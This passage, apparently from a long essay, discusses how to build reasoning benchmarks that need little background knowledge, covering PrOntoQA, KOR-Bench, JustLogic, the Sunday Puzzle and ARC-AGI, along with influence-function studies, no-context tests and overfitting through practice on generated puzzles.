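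Deleting the low-curvature components made the model much worse at reciting memorised passages, as Merullo and colleagues intended. It also damaged arithmetic and factual recall, while logical reasoning and finding facts in a supplied text held up. In this model, then, arithmetic behaves more like factual recall than logical reasoning. The model might still calculate its answers rather than recall them, since exact calculation could also rely on specialised weights. A tester who isn't interested in arithmetic can avoid the question by providing a calculator.

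### Carroll's regress

Modus ponens is the rule that allows someone who accepts both "if P, then Q" and P to conclude Q. A student can learn the fact that this rule is valid, but the logician Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 why a tester cannot supply the rule itself in the prompt like any other fact.

In the dialogue, Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the two characters discuss a small piece of Euclid:

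- **A:** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not accept that Z follows from them, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks it to grant the missing link:

- **C:** If A and B are true, Z must be true.

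Once Achilles has written C in his notebook, the Tortoise accepts A, B and C. It still does not accept Z, because it has not granted that Z follows from these three. Achilles therefore adds D, "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise accepts D too, but still not Z. Months later Achilles is still adding steps, and the Tortoise estimates that there are a thousand and one.

Adding C doesn't help, because C is just another premise. To reach Z, the Tortoise would still have to combine C, "if A and B, then Z", with A and B and conclude Z. That step is modus ponens, which C was supposed to provide. Adding D or any later premise fails too, because the Tortoise would still have to infer the conclusion from the premises.

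Carroll left the puzzle unsolved, and Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note in an introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that nobody published a reply in his lifetime. The usual lesson is that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms, and that a rule is something the reasoner applies. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, likewise said that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

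A solver needs some know-how before it reads a test prompt. If the tester writes out long multiplication step by step, the solver no longer needs to remember the method, but it still has to infer that an instruction for the units column applies to the units column in the problem it was given. Similarly, a reminder to use modus ponens may well help a language model, but only if the model can already apply the rule.

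### Procedures in the training data

A language model learns both facts and know-how from training. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues investigated whether the two come from different kinds of documents in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They asked two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, 40 factual questions each, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical tasks were two-step calculations like (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving linear equations.

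For each answer, Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to score 5 million documents from the models' training data. These functions estimate how much more or less likely the answer would have been if a document had counted slightly more in training, without the enormous amount of computation needed to retrain the model each time.

A document that influenced one slope question tended to have a similar influence on slope questions with different numbers, whereas the influence scores for different factual questions were mostly unrelated. For factual questions, the answer often appeared among the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger). For mathematical questions, this happened twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The researchers found the result of at least one step in lower-ranked documents for 13 of the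 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample.

Documents on how to calculate a slope, such as a JavaScript function that computes (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁), did rank highly for the slope questions. They were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models applied learned procedures rather than retrieving stored solutions. They could examine only a sample of the training data, so worked solutions outside it might have had more influence, although this seems unlikely for sums with small numbers. *Generalization v.s. Memorization (2024)* reached a similar conclusion by comparing the output of a family of open models with word patterns in their training data. It found that memorisation increased with model size for factual questions but not for mathematics or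 translation.

Later work suggests caution about influence functions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that linked the two halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They then checked whether influence functions would pick out those sentences for facts that only the models trained on them had learned. With models trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both halves, and 66% mentioned just one. So when an answer is missing from the top documents, that is weaker evidence against retrieval than it looks. The contrast between factual and mathematical questions is harder to dismiss, since Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both.

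*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that a related technique matched examples by the format of their answers and hardly at all by their task. It studied later training on questions and answers, whereas Ruis and colleagues used general text. Ruis and colleagues also included control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and these mostly lacked the shared pattern. Still, they thought the layout of the steps explained some of the pattern.

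Changing the training data gives more direct evidence than tracing it. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) replaced most names in the training text with labels such as PERSON184, much as SynthWorlds does to a test. The resulting models could recall almost no facts about named things, but when given the relevant passage, they did better than equivalent models trained on the original text. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the version with the most training data scored 56.7%, against 49.8% for its counterpart. All the models had extra training for each test. Facts about named things seem to be separable from the ability to use a text, at least in small models.

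Other researchers have trained models on procedures without facts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learned better from ordinary language, code and mathematics after a short first stage of training on abstract, rule-generated data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that different kinds of procedural data improve different skills. A model may therefore have learned one procedure and not another, just as it may have learned one author's birth year and not another's. Even on a knights-and-knaves test that requires no outside facts, a model trained on more worked examples of case analysis could have an advantage.

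### Knowledge that all test-takers share

A knowledge-free test is impossible, because a solver with no language and no ability to infer could not begin. A "knowledge-light" test is therefore one that relies only on knowledge everyone taking it can be expected to share. This shared knowledge does not need to be removed, because it cannot explain why one model does better than another. In the earlier formula, a fact that every model knows has *k* = 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves the scores unchanged.

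The background knowledge that test-takers share depends on who they are. Davis describes a physics question in which a passenger on an aeroplane with the window shades down dangles a ring on a chain and sees it hang straight towards the floor. Students have to say whether the plane could be speeding up. To answer, they need to know how the floor of a plane lies in relation to its wings, and Davis wonders whether this gives an unfair advantage to students who have flown. ARC-AGI is meant to avoid such advantages by assuming only core knowledge priors, which are concepts such as objects and counting that people acquire in early childhood.

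Davis's objection that human exams leave basic knowledge untested also applies to advanced subjects. Anyone who passes a chemistry exam knows that liquid spills from an overturned test tube, but a program could pass without having that knowledge.

General tests of common sense do not reliably show whether a model has the background knowledge that a reasoning test requires. In HellaSwag, one of the most popular, a model picks the most sensible ending for each short description. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, removed the descriptions or replaced them with filler text, and about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Quizzing each model on the particular items the reasoning test requires would be more informative. For the library question, that means checking that the model puts 1890 before 1900 and can identify which floor is upstairs.

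## Tasks that state every fact and rule they need

The most direct way to stop missing facts from causing errors is to invent the facts and state them all in the prompt. For example, if the tester invents a category called "brimps", no model can have learned in training whether Mip the brimp is blue.

### Invented creatures

A complete task of this kind can be very short:

- Mip is a brimp.
- Every brimp is a tollick.
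- Tollicks are not blue.

True or false: Mip is blue.

The answer takes two modus ponens steps. Mip is a brimp and every brimp is a tollick, so Mip is a tollick. Tollicks are not blue, so Mip is not blue, and the answer is "false".

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduced PrOntoQA, a program that generates questions like this one. It first builds an ontology, here a chain of three to ten categories, each a subtype of the next, and gives some of them properties such as a colour. It then follows the chain from some starting point for as many steps as the tester wants and puts the result into simple English. The tester can choose real categories with true statements (cats are carnivores), real categories with false statements, or invented categories.

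Guessing gives the right answer to half of true-or-false questions on average, so Saparov and He also checked how the models reached their answers. PrOntoQA's English is so regular that a program can translate a model's written steps back into logic and test whether each step follows from what came before.

A solver can answer "false" in the Mip example without working out what Mip is, because "blue" appears only once in the premises, next to "not". PrOntoQA adds distractor sentences to block such shortcuts, and "every dwonk is blue" would block this one.

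Adding "every tollick is a quarn" makes the task harder in another way. Once the model has worked out that Mip is a tollick, it can validly conclude that Mip is a quarn, but this doesn't help it finish the proof. Saparov and He tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, two early OpenAI models. Both were good at single steps, even about invented creatures, but when more than one valid step was available, they sometimes chose the wrong one and never finished the proof. An ordinary accuracy score would not have shown that their weakness was in planning.

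The models went wrong much less often when the categories were real and the statements true, even though the prompt always contained everything they needed. Gu and colleagues therefore consider failure on a purely invented task ambiguous, because the chain of steps may be too hard for the model, or the model may be missing the familiar facts it normally relies on.

### KOR-Bench

PrOntoQA requires only one rule of inference, applied as many times as the tester chooses. KOR-Bench is far more varied, with 125 rules. Ma and colleagues divided these equally among five categories and set ten questions on each rule.

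| Category | Sample rule | Sample question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | *A* ○ *B* = (*A* + 3*B*) × (*A* + *B*) | What is 2 ○ 1? 15 |
| Logic | Definitions of ten fallacies under made-up names | Every number has a larger one, so some number is larger than all others. Which fallacy is this? "QuantSwitch" |
| Cipher | Write the message in a zigzag over several lines, then read it line by line | Encrypt KNOWLEDGE using three lines. KLENWEGOD |
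| Puzzle | Turn one word into another, changing one letter at a time, with a valid word at every step | What is the smallest number of steps from HEAD to TALE? 5 |
| Counterfactual | A description of the world of *Attack on Titan*, a Japanese series | What is the most reliable way to preserve food? Iceburst Stone, a very cold mineral |

The team took rules from logic textbooks, websites about puzzles and ciphers, and works of fiction. They changed symbols, definitions or steps so that the exact rule was unlikely to appear in training data. People wrote or adapted most of the questions, and programs generated others, such as the ciphers. The team then tested the drafts on language models. They revised questions that models often failed, because these might be unclear, and questions that every model got right, because these might be too easy or already leaked. The benchmark's difficulty therefore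 partly reflects what models could do in 2024.

The word ladder shows how hard it is to state everything a solver needs. The rule requires valid words, but the solver has to know which words are valid. The official answer of five steps fits the route HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TALE. A solver who knows "hele", an old verb meaning to hide, can get there in four steps through HELD, HELE and HALE, and would be marked wrong for answering four.

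At the benchmark's launch in October 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, came first with 72.88%. The smaller o1-mini scored 70.16%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.96% and GPT-4o 58.00%. More than half of o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o came from the ciphers.

Ma and colleagues also measured how far prior knowledge alone could take a model, by giving it the questions without the rules.

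| Category | o1-preview, with rules | GPT-4o, with rules | GPT-4o, without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 88.8% | 86.0% | 12.8% |
| Logic | 63.2% | 52.4% | 27.2% |
| Cipher | 82.8% | 42.8% | 0.8% |
| Puzzle | 36.8% | 16.8% | 12.8% |
| Counterfactual | 92.8% | 92.0% | 9.2% |
| All | 72.9% | 58.0% | 12.6% |

By Ma and colleagues' definition, the stated rules should matter far more than background knowledge. The rules do make an enormous difference in most categories, but in the puzzle category they add only four points to GPT-4o's score, so the category barely meets the definition for that model. Many of the puzzles are familiar games such as sudoku and minesweeper, so a model may already know the rules or be able to infer them from the question.

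On the counterfactual questions, GPT-4o scored only 9.2% without the story, below the 25% or so expected from random guessing among four options. These questions are written so that the answer that is correct in real life, such as refrigeration for preserving food, is wrong. GPT-4o chose the real-life answer 81.6% of the time without the story and only 4.8% of the time with it.

Ma and colleagues compared the scores of 21 models on KOR-Bench with their scores on six other benchmarks and found the closest match with MMLU-Pro. They consider this a good sign, because MMLU-Pro puts more weight on reasoning than MMLU does. But MMLU-Pro also requires a lot of specialist knowledge, and the 21 models varied widely in size. Larger models tend to be better at both recalling facts and reasoning, so scores on the two benchmarks could match even if the benchmarks measured different things.

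The launch scores are two years old, and there is little good evidence of how current models perform. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists best scores between 56.56% and 79.3% under five headings, including one for Korean, but doesn't name the models. About three-quarters of o1-preview's errors were in logic and puzzles, so newer models had the most to gain there.

### The no-context test

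Running KOR-Bench without its rules is a form of no-context test, in which the tester asks a question without its premises or documents. If the question is self-contained, a model should then do no better than guessing, which scores about 1/*m* when there are *m* equally likely options.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JustLogic*, ran this test on their own benchmark and four others. JustLogic is a program that combines seven forms of argument, such as modus ponens, into larger arguments, and fills them with random sentences from a database of about a million general statements. A typical puzzle has these premises:

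- Either relics are artifacts or dogs are capable of barking.
- If relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.
- If dogs are capable of barking, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.

The model has to decide whether a statement, here "fertilizers contain phosphorus", is true, false or uncertain given the premises. It is true in this case, since it follows whichever half of the first premise holds. In other puzzles the premises imply that a true statement, such as "doors are solids", is false. Knowledge of the world is therefore as likely to mislead the model as to help it. (People and models can both show belief bias, a tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe.)

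Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questions without the premises.

| Benchmark | How its makers wrote it | GPT-4 without premises | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustLogic | Program | 33.7% | 33.3% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | Program | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| ProofWriter (facts and rules) | Program | 37.0% | 33.3% |
| FOLIO (formal logic) | People | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| LogiQA 2.0 (civil-service exam questions) | People | 52.1% | 25.0% |

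GPT-4 answered more than half of the LogiQA 2.0 questions correctly without seeing the accompanying text. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who write logic questions tend to unintentionally make the right answer agree with reality. One FOLIO question is about whether the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics, which a model can answer without any logic.

JustLogic's near-perfect result depends somewhat on the set-up. The prompt told GPT-4 to expect each answer about equally often. When Chen and colleagues removed that hint, JustLogic's distance from chance rose from 0.4 to 2.7 points, while CLUTRR was closer to chance, at 0.7. With the original prompt and Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, JustLogic's distance was 5.7 points. All of these gaps are much smaller than LogiQA 2.0's, which was about 25 points.

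A tester can also use the no-context score to correct the ordinary one. LINGOLY (2024) is a set of puzzles from linguistics competitions, in which solvers work out how an unfamiliar language operates from a few translated examples. Its makers report how much each model gains over its no-context score as well as its plain accuracy. (A later version, LINGOLY-TOO, also disguises the languages.)

Simple subtraction corrects too much, however. In the earlier library example, Model A recalled 30% of the answers and scored 75% with the birth years supplied. Subtracting 30 leaves 45%, although A's reasoning alone would earn 64%. The subtraction also removes questions that A remembered but could have worked out anyway. Dividing the 45 points by the 70% of questions that A did not remember gives the right figure:

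(0.75 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.64

This assumes that the remembered questions are no easier than the others. If they are easier, the corrected figure will be too low.

### Shortcuts that the test misses

A benchmark can pass the no-context test and still require little reasoning. In JustLogic, a statement whose answer is "true" or "false" always repeats or negates something in the premises, while an "uncertain" statement comes from elsewhere in the database. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple rule that checks for this overlap and for negating phrases. It performs no deduction but scores 71.8%, or 79.6% if it can use the generator's record of which sentence is which. The higher score exceeds those of seven of the ten models they tested.

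Another rule that doesn't use the premises scores 66.4%. It works because the generator usually leaves "uncertain" statements in their original wording but adds phrases such as "it is not true that" to the others. GPT-4 scored no better than chance without the premises, presumably because it hadn't learned this pattern. A no-context test therefore measures what a particular model can do without the premises, and a model trained on the generator's output might do far better.

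| | All questions | Questions the overlap rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 55.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 77.8% |

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, scores only slightly lower when the shortcut doesn't help, so most of its score probably comes from deduction. DeepSeek-R1's score drops by almost 15 points. Only 18 people took part in the human comparison, answering seven questions each, which is too little data to say confidently that GPT-5.5 is better than people at this task.

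### How a benchmark stops being self-contained

A benchmark that uses real facts can also pass a no-context test when it is new and fail it later with the same questions. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) joined simple questions into longer ones in which later steps depend on earlier answers. One example, quoted in *ConRAG* (2026), is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" The solver receives 20 paragraphs, most of them irrelevant, and has to find the place of death before looking for its currency. *MuSiQue* filtered out combinations that allowed shortcuts, and a model that could only answer one-step questions scored 30 points lower on it than on earlier benchmarks.

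Gu and colleagues point out that MuSiQue's questions were meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying paragraphs, yet Llama 3.3 70B, released in late 2024, reached an F1 score of over 26% without them. F1 measures word overlap between an answer and the answer key, so the score is not necessarily the percentage of questions the model got right. But random guessing would score close to zero because the questions are open-ended.

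Possible reasons are that newer models store more facts and that the paragraphs come from Wikipedia, which most models were trained on. The questions have also been public since 2021, so some may have appeared in a model's training data with their answers. A model might even predict the currency from the sound of Giles's name. None of these reasons applies to the question about Mip the brimp, unless that question itself leaks into training data.

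Researchers still use MuSiQue to test reasoning over several steps. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) tests models on all 2,417 answerable questions in MuSiQue's development set, with the paragraphs supplied. These scores would be easier to interpret alongside the same model's score without the paragraphs, since an old no-context result is weak evidence about a new model.

### Puzzles that assume everyday knowledge

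Some designers let tasks require background knowledge, but only what most people have. *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025) uses 594 puzzles from the Sunday Puzzle, a weekly feature on the American radio network NPR. One puzzle asks for a seven-letter food that becomes two synonyms when its first letter moves to fifth place. The answer is "brisket", which becomes "risk" and "bet". Listeners can check this answer in seconds, even though it can take hours to find.

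OpenAI's o1 scored 61% on the puzzles and DeepSeek-R1 scored 36%, even though they did about equally well on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Wu and colleagues write that o1 has "substantially better general knowledge" and acknowledge that the puzzles test recall as well as reasoning, so the gap may not reflect reasoning alone. Some puzzles come with advice to use a dictionary or an atlas. The puzzles are meant for English-speaking adults who grew up in the United States, so one about an American city is not equally easy for everyone.

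Two results are evidence that the puzzles test more than recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 18% when answering directly and 45% when allowed to reason at length, although its parametric knowledge was the same in both modes. When Wu and colleagues gave models the correct answer and asked them to explain it, they quickly did so, even for puzzles they had failed to solve. The models evidently had the vocabulary and could check the conditions.

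Recognising a word is much easier than thinking of it, though. In one puzzle, the solver must find an eight-letter word of three syllables that has an "i" in each syllable but no "i" sound. DeepSeek-R1 eventually answered "queueing", which it described as a stretch. Its training had almost certainly included the correct answer, "daiquiri", but it failed to retrieve the word. The cause could be poor recall or a poor search strategy, which are nearly the same here because the solver has to search its own memory. A tester could separate them by supplying a list of a few hundred foods with the brisket puzzle, so that the model would only have to search the list.

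The Sunday Puzzle is knowledge-light only in that it requires no specialist knowledge. It does not state the facts a solver needs, so a wrong answer could still come from missing or inaccessible knowledge. Contamination is also a risk, because Wu and colleagues took the puzzles and answers from transcripts on the web. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes a test with 19 new puzzles in the same style. The FlagEval team wrote them because researchers had already used the published puzzles to test models and there were too few new ones.

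### Training on the test's own generator

A program that generates test questions can generate training questions just as easily. A developer could train a model on a million puzzles about brimps and tollicks, none identical to a test question, and the model might learn patterns in the program's output instead of how to reason. Gu and colleagues add that many generated texts are too simple to resemble real reading material, with sentences such as "The job of David is a farmer."

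JustLogic partly addresses this second complaint. Its vocabulary has over 10,000 words, compared with about 100 in ProofWriter, and it phrases each logical relation in many ways. But its arguments are still narrow, and Chen and colleagues say that their conclusions apply only to propositional logic, which covers words like "if", "or" and "not" but cannot express "every" or "some". They recommend using JustLogic alongside other tests.

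If the questions leak, they say, anyone can generate a new test set of similar difficulty. They accept that this doesn't help against a developer who trains on the generator, because the new questions would follow the same patterns as the old ones. They can also make the arguments longer. Each question in the main test uses one to seven argument forms. With eight to eleven forms, DeepSeek-R1 scored 65% and GPT-4o 53%. Longer arguments leave models more room to improve but don't remove the shortcuts.

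Researchers who study reasoning often train and test models on the same family of puzzles. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), for example, uses 300 knights-and-knaves puzzles for training and 700 others for testing. This is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but a high score is weak evidence that a model can reason about anything else.

Some of what models learn this way does carry over. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on generated logic problems and tested it on puzzles from other sources. Its score rose from 84.6% to 93.4% on puzzles about putting objects in order, and from 64.7% to 75.1% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. Rewarding the model at random, or only for using the right format, produced no comparable gain. The model had therefore learned more than the wording of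 its training problems, although those problems and both sets of test puzzles are fairly similar.

KOR-Bench is harder to train for in this way, because its 125 rules have little in common and people adapted them by hand. But the rules are public, and a developer could write thousands of new questions for each. Ma and colleagues plan to vary details such as cipher keys and message length. That would make memorised answers useless, but a developer could still train a model on the ciphers themselves.

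## Puzzles that assume only what young children know: ARC-AGI

A model that practises on a benchmark's own generator can raise its score without getting better at reasoning about anything else. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet made a general argument about this kind of problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* and published a set of grid puzzles that he hoped would avoid it. People write each puzzle by hand around its own rule, and solving it requires no specialist facts or language. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

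### Buying skill

AI researchers often compare machines with people by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. Chollet objected that skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice. With unlimited training data, a developer can train a system to any level of skill at a task, which hides how well the system handles anything new. A chess program that has played a hundred million games will beat a child who has played fifty, though the child may be the better learner.

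Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, in a passage that *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)* (2020) quotes. Leaving out some weights and averages, the credit a system earns for mastering a task is

*GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*)

*GD* is generalisation difficulty, roughly how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. *P* is the system's priors, the relevant knowledge it started with, and *E* is its experience, or practice. If two systems master equally difficult tasks but the second had ten times as much knowledge and practice, the second gets a tenth of the credit.

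Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because Chollet defined them through the length of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can find. Adding *P* to *E* is also a problem because, as *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) points out, anyone comparing two agents has to decide how much weight to give inborn structure relative to experience.

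A tester can avoid the calculation by holding both terms constant. If all solvers have the same priors and none has practised, the tester can rank them by score alone. The ARC puzzles are an attempt to create these conditions.

### Core knowledge priors

To fix *P*, Chollet borrowed the concept of core knowledge from developmental psychology, particularly Elizabeth Spelke's work. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) give as examples the concept of an object, basic topology (such as the difference between inside and outside) and arithmetic with small whole numbers. They write that children typically acquire these concepts before the age of four and that all humans share them. Other lists also include elementary physics and agency, the idea that some things pursue goals.

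Arrows are an example of what this leaves out. Dynamically Typed's *Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* mentions them as something people have to learn, and a puzzle that relied on an arrow to mean "go this way" would give an advantage to solvers who knew the convention. ARC is designed to exclude four of the six kinds of background knowledge distinguished earlier: facts about named things, knowledge of a field, language and conventions. It keeps a small part of common sense. Procedures are harder to exclude, since a solver who habitually checks for symmetry has an advantage over one who doesn't.

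### How a task works

An ARC task consists of a few demonstrations, usually about three, and at least one test. Each demonstration is a pair of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to the test grid. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Language models usually receive the colours as digits, as in this made-up task:

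```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test

0 3 0      0 0 0      2 0 0      0 0 0      0 8 0
0 0 0  ->  0 0 0      0 0 4  ->  2 0 0      5 8 0  ->  ?
6 0 0      6 3 0      2 0 0      2 0 4      0 0 0
```

After the first demonstration, a solver might guess that every coloured cell moves to the bottom row. The second demonstration rules this out, because one of the 2s comes to rest on top of the other. A better guess is that cells fall until they hit the floor or another cell. In the test grid, the 5 and both 8s drop by one row, so the answer's rows are 000, 080 and 580. The only background knowledge involved is that things fall and do not pass through one another.

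The solver gets two attempts and has to get every cell right. Blind guessing almost never works, since even a grid of nine cells has a billion possible colourings. This is a considerable advantage over true-or-false puzzles like the one about Mip the brimp, where a blind guess is right half the time.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but makes the rules harder. According to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, the benchmark's makers removed puzzles that a computer could solve by brute force, and most puzzles now combine two or more rules. For example, cells might fall and then change colour if they complete a row.

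To keep *E* low, ARC gives every task a different rule and hides many of the tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each, one semi-private and one private. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, uses the semi-private set to test companies' models over the internet, so these tasks could leak. It keeps the private set for the final scoring of competition entries, which run offline.

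### How people and machines have scored

Two people attempted the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize recruited testers from the general public and gave each task to two to ten of them. The final set includes only tasks that at least two testers solved. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) notes that the testers had two attempts, as machines do.

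An ordinary person may not be able to solve every task in ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues selected tasks that some people had solved, so a task that eight out of ten people failed would still have qualified. The average test-taker scored 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

AI systems took about five years to master the first set and less than two to master the second. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a later version of the test, describes the early competitions. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private tasks. By 2024 the best score was 53.5%, achieved using test-time training, in which a network trains further on the demonstrations of the task it is trying to solve. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024, using an enormous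 amount of computation. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher a year later at about 1/390 of the cost.

| | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.03% | Private |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | ARC Prize leaderboard |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize leaderboard |
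| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | 91.25% | Private |

In autumn 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at around 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 91% to 96% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams in the competition passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the winning score came from hidden tasks.

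The private score is the most informative of these, because a system that runs offline on unpublished puzzles is very unlikely to have memorised their answers. But the system may still have started with more than core knowledge.

### Overfitting without memorising

A model overfits when it learns the details of its training examples instead of general patterns, and then does badly on new examples. Hidden tasks were meant to expose this. Chollet and colleagues now think that reasoning models can get around this check, even without having seen any of the hidden puzzles, by learning the domain so thoroughly that new puzzles in the same style are no longer very new to them.

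Suppose that ARC's designers tend to draw on a hundred basic moves, such as "fall", "reflect" and "fill the hole", and that each puzzle applies two of them in order. (Both numbers are invented.) A developer could then generate puzzles for all 10,000 combinations and train a model on them. The hidden puzzles would still have unfamiliar grids, but the model would only have to recognise which of the moves it had practised were involved. NVARC's makers relied heavily on computer-generated puzzles, though nobody knows how close this brings a model to having practised every kind of puzzle in the hidden set.

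In Chollet's formula, the puzzles limit *P* but not *E*. A high score might reflect efficient learning or a lot of practice, which is the ambiguity he wanted to remove in 2019.

The evidence that this has happened comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's test software gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses when it displays the puzzles to people. This is unlikely to be luck. Even if the model knew the ten colours and guessed that the digits stood for them, it would have only a 1 in 90 chance of matching both digits correctly at random.

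So the model had almost certainly learned from ARC material, but this does not show that the material explains its score. ARC Prize publishes training puzzles so that solvers can learn from them, and knowing that 3 means green does not help anyone work out what happens to the green cells. Chollet and colleagues believe that familiarity with the domain helps models solve the puzzles, but they acknowledge that they cannot say how much it helps or whether developers gave models this familiarity deliberately.

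The Decoder reports that many language models do markedly worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones, according to Poetiq, a company that builds software around such models. That gap roughly measures how much models benefit from having seen particular puzzles. Practice at the general style would raise both scores without affecting the gap, so detecting it would require puzzles that people find just as easy but that look nothing like the published ones. ARC Prize has since moved to interactive games in ARC-AGI-3, but these also require exploration and memory, so a lower score there could have several causes.

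Chollet and colleagues draw a wider conclusion, that current models reason reliably only in fields that their training data covers well and where something can check their answers. They cite ARC-AGI-2 and the 2025 successes in competition mathematics and programming as evidence. These are all successes in well-covered fields, where a model with a general ability to reason would also have succeeded. To support their conclusion, they would need to show that models fail on problems that are equally hard but poorly covered.

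One of their own results shows that scores depend on more than coverage. Poetiq's software had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly propose, check and revise its solutions, which raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. The model's weights stayed the same, so its parametric knowledge did too. The extra 23 points came from using that knowledge better, although Poetiq's method may also have contained some knowledge of the puzzles.

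Developments since January also suggest that being tied to knowledge is less of a restriction than it sounds. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's 2026 results mention a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Such a proof would be consistent with Chollet and colleagues' claim, because mathematics meets both of their conditions: its literature is vast, and a proof can be checked.

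### Solvers that start with almost nothing

The puzzles may require less knowledge than the leading models use. The best evidence of how much they require comes from systems with very little knowledge, because any puzzle these systems solve can be solved without more.

CompressARC is the most extreme of the neural networks. It has 76,000 weights, compared with billions in a typical language model, and starts from random values for every puzzle. It trains only on the puzzle it is solving, for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card, searching for the shortest description that reproduces the known grids. In the falling-cells task, stating that cells fall takes less information than listing the contents of every output grid, so this search favours the rule. The network then uses the same description to fill in the missing grid.

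CompressARC solved at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles, so the puzzles it solved can't require facts, language or practice at other puzzles. They may still require some knowledge, because CompressARC's designers built symmetries into the network so that it treats a rotated or recoloured puzzle the same way as the original. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored only 4%, about five of 120 puzzles.

The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million weights, keeps a draft answer and working notes and revises both up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues group it with CompressARC as a system without pretraining, but it doesn't learn each puzzle in isolation. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde compares it with his own small network, which trains from scratch on ARC's training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. His network scored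 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde observes that the training puzzles contain, by design, every concept the evaluation puzzles need, since the public puzzles are there to teach the core knowledge priors.

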